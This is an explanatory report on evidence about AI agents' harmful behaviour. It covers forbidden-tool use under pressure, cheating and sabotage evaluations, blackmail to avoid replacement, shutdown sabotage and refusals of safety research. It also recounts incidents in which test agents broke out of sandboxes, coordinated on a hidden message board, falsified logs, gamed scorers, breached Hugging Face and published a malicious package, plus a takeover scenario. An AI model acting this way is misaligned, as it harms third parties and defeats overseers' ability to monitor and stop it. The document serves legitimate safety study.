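Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more than six times as often. The order can even reverse, as it did when GPT-4o performed better than o3-mini without pressure but worse with it. Lewontin's fruit flies similarly had no single ranking that held at every temperature. A power company that compared two agents in normal conditions might learn very little about which would be safer in a storm.

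These agents were trying to complete an assigned task, so the results concern harm done in pursuit of someone else's goal. When the researchers asked the models whether the forbidden tool was allowed, more than 99% of their answers were no, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since the correlation between general ability and use of the forbidden tool was only about 0.1.

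The averages do not isolate the effect of pressure. A scenario counts as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, and an agent under pressure has up to 13 rounds to do so, while an agent without pressure has one. If an agent had a constant 5% chance of using the tool in each round, it would fail in 5% of scenarios after one round and 49% after 13, even if the messages had no effect. By round 13, it would also have seen the safe tool fail repeatedly. Sehwag and colleagues found that agents often used the forbidden tool immediately after a new message, in some models more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the messages matter, but each message also prompts an agent that had given up to try again. A comparison with 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being prompted to try again.

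The test of tool names doesn't have this problem, because both versions allow the same number of rounds. When the tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although its instructions still described the harm. A deployer may therefore affect an agent's behaviour just by choosing what to call its tools.

### Cheating and sabotage without prompting

An experiment in which the safe tool always fails is artificial, but testers sometimes set impossible tasks by accident. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. The model made the attempt because it kept trying to solve a broken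 test, and well-built infrastructure prevented harm.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, analysed the institute's tests of models' hacking skills. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set limits. It cheats if it goes outside those limits or breaks an explicit rule. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, yet every model tried it at least some of the time. They searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the testing software for answers.

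Cheating rates differed between models but didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect. The models took the same kind of test, so the differences between them support the view that the model matters. But choosing the best of these models wouldn't have allowed a deployer to avoid cheating altogether.

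Some of the cheating may have been an honest mistake about the rules, since the models said it was wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them afterwards. In other cases, a model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. Often the chain of thought didn't mention the issue at all, so a monitor that read nothing else would have missed the cheating.

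AISI found much less misbehaviour when it looked for sabotage of safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would change the model itself or a different one. An automated grader flagged some possible sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these cases and found that all were false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce models' autonomy.

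UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on a larger set of 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage. The two newest models almost never refused.

Finding zero cases in 297 scenarios suggests that the behaviour is not common, but it is little evidence about whether it happens rarely. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real work, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. An agent that attempted harm in 1 of 1,000 runs, like the more dangerous agent in the earlier table of breaches, would usually pass such a test.

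AISI also tested what models do when sabotage is already under way. It used another model to write the start of an attempt, cut the record off, and let the tested model continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

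All four models started from the same point, so the differences come from the models. This situation could easily arise at a company that uses several models, when one takes over another's unfinished work. AISI doesn't know whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it.

### Blackmail before and after retraining

In the best-known experiment on agents' motives, a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic tested 16 models as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent reads in the company's email that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The agent can try to stop the replacement by threatening to reveal the affair. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that, in at least some cases, models from every developer turned to "malicious insider behaviors" if they had no other means of staying in service or doing what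 they had been told to do.

The researchers tested those two motives separately. To isolate the threat of replacement, they gave the agent no explicit goal and told it that its replacement had the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In other tests, a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's led some models to leak confidential information, even without a threat of replacement.

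The blackmail by agents without an assigned goal may only partly reflect a desire to survive, because their reasoning varied. Some models argued that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claim that the new model had the same priorities, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a real preference for survival, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

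Anthropic has since changed its models' training, which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Teaching Claude Why*. The Jerusalem Post reports that teaching models principles along with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone, and that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests. This is good evidence that a developer can remove a harmful response without changing the surroundings that used to trigger it.

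A perfect score on the blackmail test is weaker evidence about how a model behaves in other situations, because the scenario was widely publicised and a developer can train against a failure it knows about. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other kinds of failure in frontier models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. A model that scores perfectly on one test may therefore still behave badly in situations that nobody has tested.

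### Taking away permission

A deployer can also respond by limiting what an agent may do. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 14,400 simulations with 12 models. The simulated decisions involved chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, in scenarios where being helpful could conflict with being harmless or honest. The rate of catastrophic choices ranged from 13% to 99%, depending on the model and setting.

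In a further experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers withdrew the agent's authority to take the catastrophic action. In most settings, the agent then took it far less often, in at most a few of every 1,000 runs. But the agent could still disobey, so this safeguard worked only because GPT-4o was usually disposed to respect it. A lock on the action would have worked with any model that couldn't break it. The experiment tested only one older model, and it doesn't show how a model with a strong reason to disobey would behave.

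A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), found a very different pattern when it put eight newer models in charge of a country's decisions, in scenarios written by experts on nuclear policy. The models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, though they threatened to do so far more often. The country a model represented affected its decisions more than sentences urging it to launch a strike did. The two studies used different scenarios, so the contrast doesn't prove that newer models are safer. The answers also often changed when the researchers ran the same scenario again, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's propensities. The most aggressive models were among the least consistent.

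### When unclear instructions look like a motive

In 2025 Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotage attempts to turn them off. The researchers gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model learned that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting the shutdown program, and then carried on with the problems.

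When Palisade told models to allow themselves to be shut down, three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied with that instruction. Two Claude 4 models and Grok 3 never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Critics pointed out that the instructions conflicted, since the models had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test, run mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to see how much this conflict mattered. They counted the model as complying only if it triggered the shutdown at once. In 1,000 runs of each version, it complied 7% of the time with no advance warning, and 84% of the time when its instructions said that a shutdown might come and that it must comply. When the instructions made clear that accepting shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied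 every time.

The researchers then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. In a final test, the shutdown came after the maths problems were finished, so the instructions no longer conflicted, and all three models complied in every run. The DeepMind team concluded that muddled instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, and that the test was better evidence of accident risk than of models pursuing their own goals.

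Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of tests even though it was instructed to allow shutdown if the task was incomplete. DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their test and found them less effective than DeepMind's prompts. Small differences in wording therefore explain at least part of the disagreement.

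Palisade also found that models resisted more when told they would "never run again" after the shutdown. This might reflect a preference for survival, but Palisade considered the prompt unrealistic and thought the models probably recognised it as fiction. A commenter on Palisade's post tried a similar line with instructions that treated accepting shutdown as part of the task, and resistance didn't noticeably increase. If these models do have such a preference, clear instructions can apparently outweigh it.

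People still disagreed about what this meant for the argument from goals. Some readers of DeepMind's results said that a model could infer that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but give more weight to a clear instruction. It could make that inference anew in each task, without any lasting goal of survival. Clarifying one instruction would then remove one bad behaviour but not the reasoning behind it. Others replied that if developers can state limits in plain language and models obey them, the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid. They worried more about an agent with long-term aims that nobody had given it.

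The two sides expect different things of future models, and the shutdown tests can't show which side is right. The agent's motive may matter less to a deployer. An agent that disables its off switch because of a badly written prompt is still running when someone needs to stop it, and nobody can write instructions that cover every situation.

Motives are also unclear when models protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw this in all seven models they tested, including cases where a model inflated another's performance review. The same article reports that a Google DeepMind team saw scheming almost vanish when it left out prompts that pressed a model to pursue its goal. Possible explanations for the protective behaviour in a second Fortune article (2026) include that the models are imitating people, who often protect others, or that they have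 a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the reason, a company that uses one agent to supervise another might get reviews that are too favourable.

### Scenarios built to elicit harm

Misbehaviour is rare enough that researchers often have to adjust a scenario until it appears. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios. Adjusting scenarios this way can make a chance result look like a real effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs whether or not it faces a threat. An experimenter writes 50 scenarios that include a threat and runs each one 50 times. At least one scenario will probably produce four or more cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 8% or higher. If the experimenter picks that scenario, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will tend to fall back to about 2%, and the threat will seem to have quadrupled the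 rate.

To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They aimed to raise the average rate of misbehaviour without favouring any one factor. This makes their comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the scenarios are still not typical of real work, so the observed rates are a poor guide to how often deployed agents misbehave.

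Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. AISI's sabotage researchers distinguished two kinds of clue: an unrealistic environment, such as a simulated user who writes oddly, and an unusual task. To make the environment more realistic, they copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then asked models to tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. On ordinary tasks, most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

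The sabotage tasks were easier to recognise as tests, even in the improved environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. In the April 2026 round, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. Souly and colleagues argue that an unusual task is less of a problem if the model would be equally suspicious of it in real use. But they also warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

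Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's 2025 study found more self-preservation when models wrote that they believed the situation was real. But in DeepMind's shutdown test, Gemini often wondered whether getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. With the warning in place, it wondered this in 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply. A person in an escape room might reason similarly if told that picking up a key would end the game.

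The same belief can be dangerous outside a test, as in the blackout caused by the mislabelled simulator. Researchers can study this without inventing a scenario by resampling real incidents. They re-run a model from a point in the incident's record, often after editing the evidence.

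## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Several wrote in their reasoning that the systems were real and that nobody had authorised them to attack. But OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards, and its staff had let the tests continue after an alert, so both sides of the dispute can cite the incident as evidence.

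Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on August 26. OpenAI described its own in a technical report. For the other, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

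### From the first signs to the shutdown

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But the agents could install software through a package service that many sandboxes shared, and that service could reach the internet.

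Agents had been misusing the package service since the spring. On May 8, during training, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required online files. The agent tried to get online by attacking the service, but failed. On May 12, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time.

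On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service, and responders then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used, and resumed the tests on July 7.

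Agents were back on the internet early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service went online, and they soon had a new message board. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running their own commands there. Within 13 hours of gaining access to one machine, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data.

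Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing whose they were. It had first noticed the attack with the help of AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and it reported the attack to law enforcement. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI had shut down most work involving the responsible family of models by July 23, but found and stopped one last version on July 29.

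The damage was far from catastrophic, but the incident matters to the dispute because the first three steps from disposition to damage all occurred. The agents were inclined to break the rules, they tried to, and the safeguards failed. They reached a company's code and credentials, but they could have reached something more critical.

### What the agents knew

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar size.

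OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They also agreed on rules for shared equipment, such as "hold" and "veto".

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% took part. But these agents were a selected group. To find the board, an agent usually had to explore a service that was only there for installing software, and most of the agents in the tests never used it.

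The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation.

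One agent saw on the board that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and decided not to join. Another agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, even though it was working from a system that agents had already hacked. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into letting an attacker in.

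No agent told a human what was happening. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some saw no way to do it because there was no user to tell. OpenAI could have given the agents a way to report problems, so their dispositions don't fully explain their silence.

The agents used harm to Hugging Face as a means to an end. They had nothing against the company, but breaking in was a step in their plan, and many of them knew it was not allowed. Their conduct was therefore neither an honest mistake nor recklessness.

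### What they wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. According to OpenAI, the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR concluded that most were trying to find out how the test would score them so they could fool the scorer.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so they hardly needed solutions. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would also check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. So they looked for ways to falsify their records, tamper with the scorer, or replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones. Many hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

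The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the intrusion did not improve their scores, and they could have received full marks days earlier by submitting the flag.

METR asked an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of past attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and an agent might want past attempts either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions. OpenAI also acknowledges that many agents that already had the flag kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer, so its account differs from METR's mainly in emphasis.

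According to both accounts, the attack arose from the test, and the agents weren't trying to survive or to hurt anyone. But they were pursuing a goal of their own, like the agent that kept returning to the coin's old location. Their goal was to get a passing score by any route, which training had often rewarded. Nobody had assigned them this goal. Their instructions told them to use the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

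Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts something very similar, since access helps with almost any task. Self-preservation is also on his list, but several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, sometimes under pressure from the others. One that still had a large budget reasoned that its own chances were already close to nil, while the result would help the team. An agent that shares its aim with hundreds of others has less reason to protect itself, and stopping one agent does less to stop the project.

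### Impossible tasks and rewarded probing

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, because ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw can't be exploited in 30–40% of the tasks.

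Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and some had far more than its products allow. The same doubt applies as with *PropensityBench*, because an agent stuck on an impossible task keeps working for longer and so has more chances to come across the board. OpenAI's figures don't separate this effect from a greater willingness to use it.

OpenAI traced some of this willingness to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by sending inputs to a hidden original and observing the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it, and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to create a social media post with a particular time on it, although the site had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, found administrator rights that it wasn't supposed to have, and used them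 to change the time.

Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did the more serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. OpenAI thinks the communication began because it had trained its models to work in teams, and they continued to communicate on tasks they were meant to do alone.

The research model was also in training during the weeks when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. The rebuilt service in July had neither, but agents running on this model soon found new ways to get both. By leaving gaps in its safeguards in May, OpenAI may have helped to create the tendency it had to contain in July. If so, the blame for what happened in July can't be divided between goals and safeguards, because the earlier safeguard failure helped to shape the agents' later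 behaviour.

### What OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI deliberately reduced its safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, the standing instructions to stay within bounds that it gives its coding products, or a second model to review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI monitored the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests.

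After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often agents try to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production instructions and the software around the model could cut this rate more than 100-fold.

The result is strong evidence that deployment matters, but it covers only attempts. As in the *Nuclear Deployed* simulations, instructions work only when the agent is disposed to follow them. People who emphasize the agent's goals could accept the result and add that these models had a disposition to follow instructions that was worth relying on, and that OpenAI failed to use it.

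A hundredfold cut might not have been enough either. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left about seven. One agent found the first working credentials and one found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others built on their work. However, seven scattered agents might never have formed a group.

The reviewing model is a safeguard in the stricter sense, because it can block an action whatever the agent intends. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. It made both assessments after studying the behaviour these systems needed to catch.

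Monitoring would have worked well partly because these agents wrote down what they were doing. METR found that they rarely thought about hiding anything from people but worked hard to deceive the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain false records, in which an agent appears to run one command but runs another. Those METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, whereas METR found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two may be referring to different logs. Either way, an agent that falsified records to deceive its overseers would be much harder to monitor.

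An alert also has to lead to action. Carlucci and colleagues worried about a stop command that comes too late. The on-call staff knew about the message board on June 27 and had enough information to justify a stop command, but decided against it. On July 5, OpenAI learned that agents had taken control of a service inside its research environment. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or didn't understand what it meant, although one of the company's teams had seen signs of it in May.

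The sandbox's failure is better evidence for the view that an agent's own goals determine catastrophic harm. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. When OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another almost at once. Safeguards should fail this way if the argument from search is right. But the agents could keep searching only because OpenAI restarted the tests.

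### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. By September, it attributed the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In August, it had listed four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also named missing safeguards as a cause, and has since tightened its isolation, monitoring and training.

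This reading gives a role to both goals and safeguards, but it comes from the company whose decisions are in question. A commentator on LessWrong objected in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. The lack of employees' reasoning is the more serious gap, because the public knows why many agents joined the attack but has no comparable record of why the staff let the run continue on June 27. The staff may have thought the activity was harmless or been reluctant to interrupt an expensive test, and those problems need different solutions.

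Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, finds the incident much more alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares it with the reward hacks known six months earlier and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She means the percentage as a distance, not a probability. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents cooperated on ambitious projects that outlasted individual agents.

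In a clarification on August 30, Cotra explained how another jump of this size might lead to a takeover. Agents could secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect them. They could then recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the hidden group could gain control of the company and its future AI systems, on which governments and armies might by then depend. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but she doesn't predict a takeover by that date.

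The incident supports Cotra's claims about cooperation and ambition better than her claims about what comes next. She acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. Her scale also doesn't show how far apart its points are. Moving from fooling a scorer to fooling a developer for months may be a short step for a model that already has the skills, or it may require a lasting aim that these agents lacked. One reader suggested a simpler description, in which the system tries very hard to complete its task and finds that communicating and hiding information are useful. Safeguards matter in Cotra's scenario too, because every stage requires people to miss the signs or fail to respond.

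*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a Princeton University report by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), takes almost the opposite view. They attribute the incident to "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards. They count 64 days between May 26, when OpenAI's team saw the first signs, and July 29, when the company found the last version of the model still running. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled these agents, and they argue that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from what its managers decided.

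The timeline is the best part of their case because it includes several occasions when OpenAI could have stopped the tests and did not. Their claim that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions is less useful for settling this dispute. Humans also decided to train the research model for persistence, and the training tasks rewarded it for probing. Those decisions shaped the dispositions that led to the intrusion. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it can be fully responsible for the incident whichever cause mattered more.

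Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, gives both kinds of explanation in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. He argues that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls on their own.

### Changes that would probably have prevented it

Each of the changes below would probably have prevented the intrusion, or at least made it much smaller.

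| Change | Why it would probably have worked | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the tests after the June 27 alert until someone understands the cause | The agents that attacked Hugging Face started on or after July 7 | A later test might have had the same gaps |
| Remove every route from the sandboxes to the internet, including through shared services | The agents needed the internet to find credentials and to reach Hugging Face | Agents might have found another unknown flaw |
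| Give each agent a separate package service | The agents could not have used it to share their discoveries | One persistent agent might have got in alone |
| Monitor the agents' reasoning and pause the run after a serious alert | OpenAI estimates more than a day's warning | Staff had already let a run continue after an alert |
| Use the production instructions and software | They cut attempts more than 100-fold in preliminary experiments | A few agents might have been enough |
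| Remove the unsolved tasks, or let agents report that a task is impossible | These tasks made up 93% of those on the board | Some agents with solvable tasks also used the board |
| Train the model to stop at the limits of its task | Some agents did refuse to take part | Nobody knows how reliable such training would have been |
| Fix the flaws in Hugging Face's systems | The agents used them to run their own commands | The agents were searching for others |

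Most of these changes concern deployment, but the number of rows is a poor measure of importance because one could easily split isolation into five measures or training into four. If each change alone would have prevented the intrusion, then the agents' disposition, the impossible tasks, the leaky sandbox and the decision to continue were all necessary for it, and this test can't show which mattered most.

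The changes differ more in their drawbacks and in how widely they would help. OpenAI could have stopped the run in June, which would have delayed the test. Training a model to respect limits takes much longer and may not fully succeed, but it would also help in places where nobody is watching for an alert. The production instructions could make a test like this one less useful, since they might stop the model from showing everything it can do. Removing the route to the internet would have kept the test useful if OpenAI had supplied the necessary software in advance.

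Comparing the two models could show how much the research model's training mattered, but neither investigation reports how many agents OpenAI launched on each. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. If it also accounted for 5% of the agents launched, agents on the two models were about equally likely to take part. If it accounted for half of the agents launched, those on the research model were about 19 times as likely to take part.

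### What outsiders have not checked

METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

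As a result, outsiders have looked much more closely at the agents than at the company. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't try to confirm it. OpenAI is the only source for the hundredfold reduction, the estimate of a day's warning and the account of the June 27 decision. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the new details it uncovered.

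Even the evidence about the agents has weaknesses. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied, but couldn't rule this out. The investigators also couldn't run the research model under different conditions, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

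Later disclosures make the incident look less like a one-off. In August, OpenAI described it as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. But an employee had already told *Time* magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while", as the think tank CNAS (2026) noted in July. By November, other companies and researchers had disclosed at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In its September update, OpenAI still ranked the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe incident it had identified from its models.

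On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator rights. The problem therefore wasn't confined to the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. But the second model had an advantage the first had lacked, because OpenAI had not yet found and removed the stolen keys.

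## The incidents in which a misconfigured test reached real systems

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, so the models didn't need to escape from a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On September 9, after finding a fourth, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour in these incidents misaligned.

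### The shared setup

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests where the model has to retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, a company Anthropic works with on such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models had been through their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters that its released products use to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

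Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, it noticed that the search had missed some runs with internet access, and it found the fourth incident among them. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved only seven runs, which suggests that such intrusions were rare. But this is little evidence of how often a model would attack if it had the chance, because most of the other runs probably offered no route to a real target.

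### What the four models did

In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model tried to use the command for abandoning the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped it from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also explored its surroundings, broke into a third party's machine, and found a password that gave it administrator access. It read one person's personal information before its budget ran out.

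Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. Four runs of the exercise ended this way. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then scanned nearby addresses, assumed the machines there were other competitors' targets, and broke into one organisation's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

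Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model read a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to register and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked.

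Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic relied mainly on what the models had written. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation, as Anthropic had told them it was. Anthropic thought this mistake was arguably reasonable because security exercises often include realistic details. It saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and noted that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped by itself. On this reading, the incidents closely resemble the blackout caused by the mislabelled simulator.

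But the models' reasoning already gave grounds for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment called these problems recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

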